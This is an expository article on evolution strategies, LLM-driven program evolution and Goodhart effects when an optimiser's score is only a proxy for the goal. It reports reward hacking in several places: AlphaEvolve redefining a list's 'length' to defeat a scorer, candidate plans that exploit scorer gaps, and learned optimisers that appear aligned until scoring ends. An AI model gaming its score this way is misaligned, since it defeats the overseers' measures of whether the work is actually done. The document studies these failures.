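# Evolution strategies and other black-box optimisers when the score is only a proxy for the goal

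## Black-box search and the gap between a score and a goal

A black-box optimiser is a search method that uses only the scores of candidates, not information about how those scores are computed. It proposes candidates (engineering designs, computer programs, sets of neural-network weights), a scorer returns a number for each, and the optimiser uses those numbers to propose the next ones. In their work on *solar*, a collection of test problems built on a simulated solar power plant, Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues (2024) define black-box optimisation by the condition that one learns an output only by submitting an input.

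Most neural networks are instead trained with a gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. Computing a gradient requires a formula that can be differentiated from beginning to end, and many things that people want to improve have no such formula. The solar plant is a typical case. A designer chooses the height of the tower, the number of mirrors and so on, and a chain of numerical models, usually slow to run, calculates how the plant would perform. Some simulators also fail to return a result for some inputs. Andrés-Thió and colleagues cite a helicopter rotor blade for which about 60% of the calls to the vibration simulation return no value. Programs are difficult for another reason, since changing one character of code may do nothing or may break the whole program. A person's opinion can't be differentiated either.

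*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a language model on how its answer to a question relates to a second answer, about its own knowledge. The score depends on both answers together, which fits badly with gradient training on individual examples, so the researchers used a black-box method.

Many such methods are population-based, meaning they handle a group of candidates at a time. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to Solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez, 2023) describes a loop in which the algorithm compares the scores within a population, selects the best members and generates the next population from them. Each round is called a generation, and the best-scoring candidate so far is called the incumbent. Selection pressure is how strongly the search favours high scores. It grows with the number of candidates, the number of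 generations and the strictness of the cut. Keeping the best one of a thousand candidates, for example, is far stricter than keeping the better half of ten.

### Goal, score and discrepancy

The people who run a search want something from it. Call this the intended objective, G, whether or not anyone can write it down. What the optimiser receives is a proxy score, M, and the discrepancy ξ is whatever separates the two. For every candidate x:

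M(x) = G(x) + ξ(x)

The notation comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which also explains why people do not simply optimise G. G may take too long to compute, be impossible to describe formally, or be unknown. The paper's example is the quality of a scientist, which institutions replace with the impact of the scientist's work, and then replace impact with a count of citations.

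Sometimes people find out what G is only by seeing a search fail to achieve it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through three months and more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and edit candidate programs. The participants typically launched an exploratory run, looked at the results, and started again with a changed objective. A G that shifts like this is harder to approximate than the equation suggests, though the equation still holds for whatever they wanted at the end.

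A large discrepancy does no harm if it is the same for every candidate. If ξ were always 50, ranking by M would be the same as ranking by G. Echevarrieta and colleagues rely on this when they replace a slow objective with a faster, less accurate one. Their method looks for the fastest version that still ranks the candidates properly, and in some cases it reaches the same result in less than half the time. Problems arise when ξ differs from one candidate to the next, because the search can then raise M by finding candidates with a high ξ.

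### A delivery planner

Suppose a courier firm has one van and 40 parcels to deliver in a day. An optimiser proposes delivery plans, a simulator calculates how much fuel each plan uses, and the score is 100 minus the fuel in litres. The managers want to save fuel and deliver every parcel, but nobody included delivery in the score because nobody imagined a plan that left parcels behind. Suppose the managers, if asked, would consider each undelivered parcel as bad as burning 20 litres of fuel. G is then the score minus 20 for each undelivered parcel, and ξ is 20 times the number of undelivered parcels.

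| Plan | Fuel (litres) | Undelivered | M | ξ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the current route | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B: the same stops in a better order | 52 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| C: as B, without three remote farms | 41 | 3 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| D: the van stays in the yard | 0 | 40 | 100 | 800 | −700 |

From plan A to plan B, the score and the goal both rise by 8, and the firm is better off. From B to C, the score rises by another 11 while G falls by 49. Plan D gets the highest possible score. The M column rises throughout, so it doesn't show that G starts to fall after B.

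Plans C and D are exploits, which are candidates that score high because of a flaw in the scorer but fail the intended objective. Moving from B to either one is misoptimisation, meaning that the proxy score rises while the intended objective doesn't improve or gets worse. D is less worrying because somebody will notice a van that never leaves. C's failure is harder to notice because 37 of the 40 parcels arrive and the fuel report looks excellent.

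FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to run a search of this kind on warehouse routing in Poland, and according to Google Cloud the result now runs in production. The new routing returns some orders to the main pool so that a better-fitting route can pick them up later. This is a sensible saving if the later route comes, but a scorer that counted only the current route would score a postponed order the same as a forgotten one.

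One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had written a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. This exploit defeats any scorer that relies on the length of a list. The same study also describes misoptimisation without an exploit, in runs where the score crept upwards by chance and nothing real improved.

### Where the score comes from

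In the delivery example, the score is a rule written by hand. Program evolution mostly works this way. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a function that turns each candidate into one or more numbers. When the task is to find a large graph (a network of points and links) with some property, the function runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns its size. The errors in a written rule are omissions and loopholes. They are usually the same on every run, so a candidate that benefits from one will benefit again.

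The score can also come from a trained model, such as a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. AlphaEvolve lets users add grades from a language model for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as the simplicity of a program. The errors in a learned score depend on what the training data contained. If the courier firm had trained a model on its managers' ratings of last year's plans, all of which delivered everything, the model would have had no examples showing that dropping parcels is bad, so its score for plan C would be a guess.

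The third source is a person's ratings. A manager looking at the plans on a map would reject D at once but might well pass C. People also get tired, disagree with one another and judge only what they are shown, and they are usually too slow for a search that needs thousands of scores. This is a large part of why rules and trained models do most of the scoring.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary management in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rephrasing.

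Both versions are loose. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that people have stretched the term until its meaning is unclear. They also note that Campbell's law, a similar warning that social indicators distort the processes they monitor, arguably came first. They use a narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds by mechanism: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

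The delivery planner fits this definition well. Every plan that human dispatchers draw up delivers all the parcels, so ξ is zero and fuel ranks these plans perfectly. A manager who tested the score on last year's plans would have found nothing wrong with it. The relationship fails only for plans no dispatcher would have proposed, and a search for low fuel leads directly to those plans.

### Two present uses

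The first use is to adjust the weights of a language model. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and training changes the weights to make well-rated outputs more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant, samples a group of answers to the same question and rates each answer against the rest of the group. GRPO needs no gradient from the scorer, but it needs the gradient of the model's output probabilities. An evolution strategy (ES) works without either gradient. It adds random noise to the weights to create a population of slightly different models, scores each one, and moves the weights towards those that scored well. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Salimans and colleagues, showed that this could compete with reinforcement learning on video games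 and simulated robots, with networks far smaller than today's. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), by Qiu, Gan and colleagues, applied ES to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It needed a population of only 30, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far tuning has moved a model from where it started. For each output the tuned model produces, one divides its probability under the tuned model by its probability under the original and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over outputs. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. A model that used to answer yes and no equally often, and now always answers yes, has moved by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) plots the reward that GRPO runs gain against this distance,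 so runs can be compared by how much reward they gained for a given amount of change.

The second use is program evolution, in which a large language model modifies candidate programs. The system keeps a database of programs and their scores. It shows some of the better ones to the language model, asks for a modification, scores the new program and stores the result. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, rather than evolving the objects directly. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it could. A call to the language model takes much more compute than a single trial, but one call could set off millions of trials, each of which is a chance to hit a flaw in the scorer.

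The method is now available commercially. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that every Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the tool is built for problems where all the candidates are functionally correct and only some perform well. Plans C and D break that assumption. If incorrect candidates are possible, the user's scorer has to catch them.

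### Two different problems

People sometimes file other failures under the same heading, such as a search that cannot raise its score. Bäuerle and colleagues reproduce a conversation about an experiment that looked for a small number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) to slice every edge in a geometric problem. The score gave no credit for coming close, so after the easy solutions the search kept trying new ideas with no sign of which were better. The remedy under discussion was partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The mathematician pointed out that in this problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", and the team replied by proposing a heavy penalty for missed edges. This was a failure of search, and M never rose. But partial credit guides the search by rewarding constructions that nobody wants, so a score that is easier to raise may well contain more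 ξ.

The other is a trained system that acquires aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a search over a rich enough space may turn up candidates that are themselves optimisers, whose goals differ from those of the outer search and which have reason to look aligned with it. That could happen even if the score captured the goal perfectly, provided a candidate behaved well until scoring ended. Misoptimisation doesn't require a candidate to have aims, and Plan D, a blank route sheet, has none. The two problems can occur together when the candidates are language models, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

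Misoptimisation raises three questions. The first is how the search behaves, including which candidates it reaches as selection pressure grows and when it leaves the region where M follows G. The second is what anyone can infer about G. The courier firm's optimiser has four numbers, 40, 48, 59 and 100, and it is far from clear that a longer list would reveal that parcels matter. The third is what limits the damage. The firm could count deliveries in a held-out test that the search never receives as feedback, read the winning plans before using them, or stop the search early. Each of these would have to take effect somewhere between plan B and plan C.

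## How evolution strategies turn scores into changes

An evolution strategy works on candidates that are lists of numbers, because it improves them by nudging. The weights of a neural network are such a list, usually written as one long parameter vector θ. A single generation has four steps:

1. Draw N noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each is as long as θ, and every entry comes at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
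2. Form the candidates θ + σεᵢ and get a score Mᵢ for each from the scorer.
3. Normalise the scores. Subtract the generation's mean score from each one and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Zᵢ.
4. Replace θ with θ + α × (the mean of Zᵢεᵢ over all N candidates).

The update adds noise to θ if it led to an above-average score and subtracts it if it led to a below-average score. Qiu and colleagues tune language models this way with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Every perturbed model outputs its most probable next word at each step, so any difference in score comes from the weights and not from random sampling.

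Suppose the courier firm wants to choose its van's cruising speed, which is now 80 km/h. At a speed of θ km/h, the day's round takes 52 + (θ − 60)²/50 litres of fuel, so the most economical speed is 60 km/h. The score is again 100 minus the fuel, so 80 km/h scores 40. The optimiser starts at θ = 80 with N = 4, σ = 5 and α = 5, and has no access to the fuel formula.

| Noise ε | Speed (km/h) | M | Z | Z × ε |
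|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83 | 37.4 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| −1.2 | 74 | 44.1 | 1.23 | −1.48 |
| 1.4 | 87 | 33.4 | −1.40 | −1.96 |
| −0.4 | 78 | 41.5 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

The last column averages −0.98, so the speed changes by 5 × −0.98 and becomes 75.1 km/h, which would score 43.4. All four rows push the speed down, because the fast candidates scored badly and the slow ones scored well. The new θ is a speed that the scorer hasn't evaluated. The method doesn't adopt the candidate at 74 km/h, even though it scored higher than the new θ would.

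### What the update climbs

The quantity that rises, on average, is the mean score over a cloud of candidates centred on θ:

J(θ) = E[M(θ + σε)]

Its slope can be worked out without differentiating M. Write a candidate as x = θ + σε. Then J is the integral of M(x) times p(x), where p is the density of a bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves M(x) alone, so only p needs differentiating. The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, and for a bell curve the derivative of log p is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore:

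∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[M(θ + σε) ε]

Summing Mᵢεᵢ over N candidates and dividing by Nσ estimates the right-hand side. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* and point out that J is smooth even where M jumps. If the van's fuel gauge showed only whole litres, M would be flat between jumps, but J would still slope towards 60 km/h.

The true slope at 80 km/h is −0.8 points per km/h. With the raw scores in the table, the estimate is close to zero, because the four noise values add up to 0.4 instead of zero and that sum multiplies the 39 points all the candidates share. Subtracting the mean first gives −0.80. An estimate this close from four candidates is luck, but the improvement shows why step 3 matters. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes only the length of the step, and Qiu and colleagues also absorb the factor 1/σ into α.

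Because M = G + ξ, J is the cloud's average of G plus its average of ξ. The slope of J is the sum of their slopes, and the optimiser receives only that sum. If driving slower made the driver miss the last deliveries, that loss would be part of ξ, and the four scores in the table would be the same. Qiu and colleagues argue that a score is harder to exploit when the search optimises a whole cloud, but this is an empirical claim that the derivation doesn't settle.

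### Ranks instead of scores

As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes, the standardised scores in step 3 are Qiu and colleagues' choice, while *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* used ranks. A rank-based method sorts the candidates and gives each a fixed weight according to its place. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) gives the lower half of the population zero weight and gives better candidates in the upper half larger weights. The method in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) adds the noise of the best quarter, subtracts that of the worst quarter and ignores the rest. Of the four speeds above, it would use only 74 and 87 km/h.

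Any strictly increasing transformation of M therefore leaves the run unchanged. If we cube every score in the table, 74 km/h is still first and 87 km/h is still last, so θ moves by the same amount. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses ranks for this reason, and *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) makes it a design principle that optimising a function or its cube should give the same result. Standardised scores have a much weaker version of this property. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change them, but cubing every score does.

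Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. Ye proves that, for smooth functions with noisy scores, the bound on the number of evaluations is still of the same order as for methods that use the values. This result concerns how fast the optimiser climbs M, regardless of what M leaves out.

Ranking discards the gaps between scores, which has both benefits and drawbacks when the score is imperfect. Suppose one of 30 candidates exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a million points, while the other 29 score between 40 and 50. Standardising the scores gives the exploit a weight of about 5.4 and each of the others about −0.19, so the real differences among the 29 almost vanish from the update. Evenly spaced rank weights give the exploit only slightly more weight than the runner-up, so the differences among the others still affect the update. But ranking doesn't make the order more accurate,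 and an exploit that wins by half a point gets the same top weight as one that wins by a million.

### Changing the shape of the cloud

The methods so far spread their noise equally in all directions. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the shape of the cloud. It keeps a covariance matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. The matrix records how far the cloud extends in each direction and which parameters tend to vary together. In each generation, CMA-ES updates both the centre and this matrix using rank-based weights, as *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) describes.

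Suppose the firm tunes speed and tyre pressure together, and the best candidates combine a low speed with a high pressure. For each candidate, CMA-ES multiplies its two displacements from the centre. It then averages these products, giving more weight to better candidates, and blends the result into the matrix. The round cloud stretches into an ellipse along the diagonal between low speed with high pressure and the reverse, so the next generation contains more candidates that combine low speed with high pressure. The same 2012 analysis shows that the core of this procedure, if it used raw scores and one common learning rate, would follow the natural gradient of the expected score, which is the direction of steepest increase when distance is measured by how much the cloud changes.

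The size of the matrix is the obstacle for large models. A thousand parameters need about half a million entries, and seven billion would need more than 10¹⁹. Qiu and colleagues list earlier uses of CMA-ES on language models, which tuned only the 325 parameters of a last layer or at most 1,600 parameters in small added components. For full-size models, researchers use the round cloud instead.

### Billions of parameters

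Storing even one noise vector takes a lot of memory at this scale, since it has as many entries as the model has weights. The solution, which goes back to the 2017 work, is to store only the seed that starts the random number formula, because the same seed always produces the same numbers. Qiu and colleagues add the noise to the model one layer at a time, score the result, and restore the weights by regenerating the noise and subtracting it. At the end of the generation they regenerate each vector once more to apply the update. Machines working in parallel need to exchange only scores, and the list of seeds and scores is also a compact record of the run.

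The other surprise was the small population of 30. Qiu and colleagues may overstate the drop from earlier work, since Sarkar and colleagues give the largest population in the 2017 work as 1,440, not 10,000 or more. Even so, 30 random directions seem far too few to search a space with billions of dimensions.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory that led the work of Qiu and colleagues, examined such runs in detail. They tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and compared every perturbed copy with its unperturbed parent. Early on, many copies scored higher than the parent. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving.

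In their explanation, random noise vectors in a space with billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they damage the model by roughly the same amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which vectors contain a little of a useful direction. Averaging then adds up these small contributions, while the useless parts largely cancel. In the simplest version of their model, with d parameters and N candidates, each update moves by α in the useful direction and by α√((d − 1)/N) sideways, in directions that don't affect the score. For seven billion parameters and N = 30, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful one. More candidates reduce only the sideways movement, so once it is small enough to do no harm, adding more helps little. On Sudoku, this point came at around 30 candidates.

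With smaller noise, more copies beat the parent, but training was slower because the differences between candidates were too small to distinguish from random variation in the score. Once the noise was large enough, the candidates were so far from the parent that their scores gave little information about the slope near it.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but concludes that drift is harmful, because practical perturbations lie almost at right angles to the useful direction, so the model drifts a long way for little progress and training becomes unstable. The paper proposes searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. The experiments by Dailey and colleagues are good evidence that drift need not stop the score from rising, but they don't show that drift is harmless in general. For example, a Sudoku score doesn't measure damage to a model's French,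 and if people want the model to keep its French, that damage is part of ξ.

The population size that works is not always 30. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters declined late in training with populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving with 32 and 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, populations from 16 to 64 gave much more similar results. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about population size to normalisation and the type of score. With two candidates, standardising the scores turns any difference between them into +1 and −1, so one extra correct answer counts as much as a hundred. Without normalisation, populations of two improved on school mathematics problems where the normalised version collapsed or got worse.

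Sarkar and colleagues scaled evolution strategies to very large populations. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, in the simplest case a single column and a single row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest case needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All candidates can then share most of the computation, which made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. The update sums many of these noise matrices, so it isn't limited to their simple structure and can still change the weights in any direction. In one experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch with a population of more than a million.

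The shortcut slightly distorts the slope that EGGROLL follows. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that the average EGGROLL step is a damped version of the slope of J, with more damping in some directions than in others. It also constructs a function on which the method moves away from the maximum. The distortion disappears for quadratic functions and becomes small when the noise is small, and for a matrix 4,096 wide the simplest patterns add only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. The paper's practical finding may be more useful. EGGROLL scores every direction twice, once added and once subtracted. Replacing the second score with a comparison against the average of the other candidates gave significantly better results in the same time in 11 of 14 settings, and significantly worse results in none.

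### Keeping the best

Dailey and colleagues trace the oldest evolution strategy to Ingo Rechenberg's work in 1965. One parent produces one offspring, and the better of the two survives, with no averaging. This is the (1+1) loop, and *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) cautions against confusing it with the newer method that now shares its name. Starting from 80 km/h, the loop would reject 83 and accept 74, which would become the next parent. If the scorer always returns the same number for the same candidate, the score never falls from one parent to the next.

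A (1+1) loop would stall in the runs that Dailey and colleagues studied, because hardly any offspring beat the parent. They also tried a compromise, taking the best of 30 noise vectors and shrinking it to the size of a normal update. This improved the model, but less than the weighted average did. When updates are averaged, a candidate that exploits a flaw in the score contributes only one term to the sum, whereas in the (1+1) loop it becomes the new parent and every later candidate has to beat its inflated score.

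Truncation selection applies the same idea to a population, for example by keeping the 10 highest-scoring of 100 candidates and breeding the next 100 from them. Like the (1+1) loop, it uses only the order of the scores. Archives and islands both preserve variety. An archive keeps the highest-scoring candidate of each kind, and islands are separate populations that occasionally exchange members. If the courier firm's archive grouped plans by the number of parcels delivered, plan B would survive as the highest-scoring plan that delivers all 40, even though C and D score higher. This protection depends on someone thinking to group the plans by parcels delivered.

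### When a language model proposes the changes

In LLM-driven program evolution, a language model's edits to the better-scoring programs take the place of the random noise.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The task is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in 1s. Each program produces two grids. If the first grid is valid, it earns a point for every 1 it contains, and this score is doubled if the grid equals the record so far and quadrupled if it beats it. If the first grid is invalid, it earns −1. The second grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than chance would predict. After 300 or more rounds per grid size, at a cost of $15 to $30, the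 search settled three previously open cases, including a maximum of 116 1s for an 11 by 21 grid.

The published pseudo-code doesn't rescore old programs, so a program that once set a record with 100 ones keeps its 400 points, while a later one that equals a record of 116 gets only 232. The scores used for selection are therefore a proxy even for the number of ones.

The proposing model also uses information that isn't in the score. Bhan and colleagues saw that some programs relied too heavily on random guessing, so they explicitly discouraged this during the mutation step without changing the scoring rule. In AlphaEvolve, as Georgiev and colleagues describe it, the model reads the parent programs and advice from a human expert, and its prompts can include detailed feedback. Its predecessor FunSearch showed the model only earlier solutions and used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs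 thousands. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models, so this reduction can't be credited entirely to the extra information. But Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

By the strict definition, this is no longer pure black-box search. The selection step still uses only scores, but the proposals come from a model that may understand the task and, if the prompt describes the scoring, the scorer too. This could help, since a model that knows it is planning a parcel round may never suggest leaving the van in the yard, even if the score would reward it. It could also hurt. If the prompt says that only fuel counts, the same model could drop the three remote farms on its first attempt, without needing thousands of random changes to find the idea.

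## Why selecting on an imperfect score overshoots

The search keeps the candidates with high scores, whether random noise or a language model proposes them. This selection alone makes the winning score too high on average, even if the scorer's errors average to zero for each candidate. Most winners come first partly because they are good and partly because the scorer overrated them.

Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Suppose a scorer rates a fixed set of candidates with random errors, so that each candidate's score averages to its G. In every run, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the candidate with the best G. The highest score therefore averages at least the best G in the set, and the winner's G can't be higher than that. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and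 relates it to overfitting, where a statistical model fits chance patterns in its data that won't recur.

We can calculate the size of the effect if G and ξ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, G and ξ each make up half of any given score M on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

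| Candidates | Winner's M | Winner's G | Winner's ξ | Best G available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles the winner's G, so the longer search was worth running. But the winner's score of 4.58 overstates its G by 2.29. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns experiments that compare versions of a product, separates this overstatement from regret, the value lost by picking the wrong candidate. Regret here is 0.45 with 10 candidates and 0.95 with 1,000. Halving every score would remove the overstatement on average, but it wouldn't change the regret because the same candidate would still win.

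### When the goal stops rising

In that example, G keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, because extreme values of a bell curve are very rare. A total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from G = 5 and ξ = 5 as from G = 0 and ξ = 10. High scores therefore come mostly from candidates whose G and ξ are both fairly high.

Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, behave differently. Their probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the density of both quantities falls as 1/x^3.5 from x = 1 upwards, a total of 10 made of 1 and 9 is about 36 times as probable as one made of two fives. Most high totals then come from one extreme value, and if ξ has the heavier tail, that value is usually ξ.

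El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several such pairings, two of which have G spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table below shows the average G of the candidates that survive. The exponential ξ has a mean of 0.1. The power-law ξ is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any x above 0.1 with probability (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Share kept | G and ξ both bell curves | Uniform G, exponential ξ | Uniform G, power-law ξ |
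|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top tenth | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The exponential column is flat because an exponential variable is memoryless, which means that once ξ has passed some level, the chance that it goes one unit further is the same whatever that level was. G can't exceed 1, so once the cut-off is above 1, only a larger ξ can get a candidate past a higher one. Among candidates that passed the lower cut-off, those with a high G and those with a low G are equally likely to pass the higher one.

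A power-law ξ above x averages 1.67x, so its expected overshoot grows with x. A candidate with a low G needs a larger ξ to be selected, and those that are selected overshoot by more. Among the top candidates, a higher score therefore goes with a lower G, and the average G falls back towards 0.50, its value without selection. Yet M and G have a correlation of 0.89 across all candidates, and most people would accept M as a good proxy on that basis. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is this correlation, can be counterproductive. Here that rule would stop the search at the top 52%, which is far too early because the average G keeps rising until about the top tenth.

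Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general conditions, again for independent G and ξ. The average G of the survivors falls back to its unselected level as the cut-off rises if three things hold:

- G has a finite average.
- ξ is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two draws exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one draw does. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.
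- The tail of G is much lighter. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though it is only as bad as not selecting at all. They also prove that G rises without limit if G has no upper bound and the tail of ξ is light enough that P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) shrinks to zero as t grows. A normal distribution meets this tail condition, but an exponential distribution doesn't because its ratio is constant.

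Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four kinds, according to what happens as the cut-off on M rises:

| Goodhart effect | Correlation of M and G among survivors | Average G of survivors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum | Power-law G with a heavier tail than a power-law ξ |
| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Reaches its maximum | Independent bell curves |
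| Weak | Any | Stays below its maximum | Uniform G with exponential or power-law ξ |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum | Exponential G with a power-law ξ that tends to be largest where G is smallest |

In the bell-curve example, which is the benign kind, M and G have a correlation of 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.25 within the top thousandth. Somebody who examined only that top group would conclude that the score was nearly useless, even though selecting on it had raised G a great deal. The two papers also define "strong" differently. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it for any case where the correlation among top candidates turns negative, which includes uniform G with power-law ξ. Under the 2025 definitions that case is weak, because G ends at its average rather than its minimum.

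### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

The courier firm's discrepancy is the same every time the simulator runs and is large exactly where G is low, so it is not like a random draw. If real discrepancies are like this, theorems about independent random errors may not apply to them.

Assuming that the error is random is a smaller problem than assuming that it is independent of true quality. The theorems require M, G and ξ to vary across the candidates that a search might draw, and a fixed flaw does vary in this way, since some plans drop parcels and others don't. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were independent, hard selection on such models should work. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had shown in 2023 that it eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between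 error and quality explains the difference.

An example in their paper shows how fragile the good results are. G follows a standard bell curve. The scorer is exact for candidates with a G below −1 or above 1 but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. An exactly scored candidate needs a G of at least 8 to score 8 or more, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion. A mediocre candidate with a G of 1 needs a noise value of at least 7, which has a probability of about one in 4,300. As the cut-off rises, almost all the survivors are mediocre, and their average G approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but candidates at the upper edge of the noisy range need the least noise to pass, so they come to dominate.) If the scorer added the same noise to every candidate, the average G would rise without limit, so making the scorer more accurate for the best candidates makes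 the search worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which hard selection on M drives G towards minus infinity. The discrepancy has zero mean and the same variance at every level of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse. Checking the average and spread of the scorer's errors would therefore not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to drop the independence assumption, and they work out two families of distributions. In one, G and ξ are bell curves with covariance c. At a high cut-off m, the average G of the survivors is roughly

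m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

With Var(G) = 2 and Var(ξ) = 1, the multiplier is 0.67 if the covariance c is zero, 0.63 if c is 0.5 and 0.75 if c is −0.5. A negative covariance raises the multiplier because the scorer underrates good candidates, so a candidate needs an even higher G to reach the cut-off.

The paper concludes that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light, but its result requires Var(G) to be greater than Var(ξ). If the discrepancy instead varies more than the goal and rises steeply enough as the goal falls, the multiplier becomes negative even with light tails. For example, if Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers G by a quarter of a point.

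Their other family produces the strong effect. G is exponentially distributed, and ξ tends to be larger when G is lower. The average G of the survivors shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cut-off and a larger b means a lighter tail for ξ. Raising the cut-off tenfold divides that average by 100 if b is 3 and by 1,000 if b is 4. A lighter tail makes the effect worse here, contrary to the usual warning, because the outcome depends on how ξ varies with G as well as on the tail of ξ.

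The results cover two families of dependence, but no general theorem yet predicts the outcome for an arbitrary one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that when nobody can write G down, nobody can measure the tail of ξ, so the point where G begins to fall can't be found in advance. They also argue that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. That argument depends on their further claim that any score leaves many things people value unconstrained, because ignorance about the tail isn't enough to support it. The further claim is examined in another model, which doesn't use probability.

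### Scores that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. The score depends on only some of these attributes. A shared resource constraint limits how high they can all go, and each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser raises the score as far as the constraint allows.

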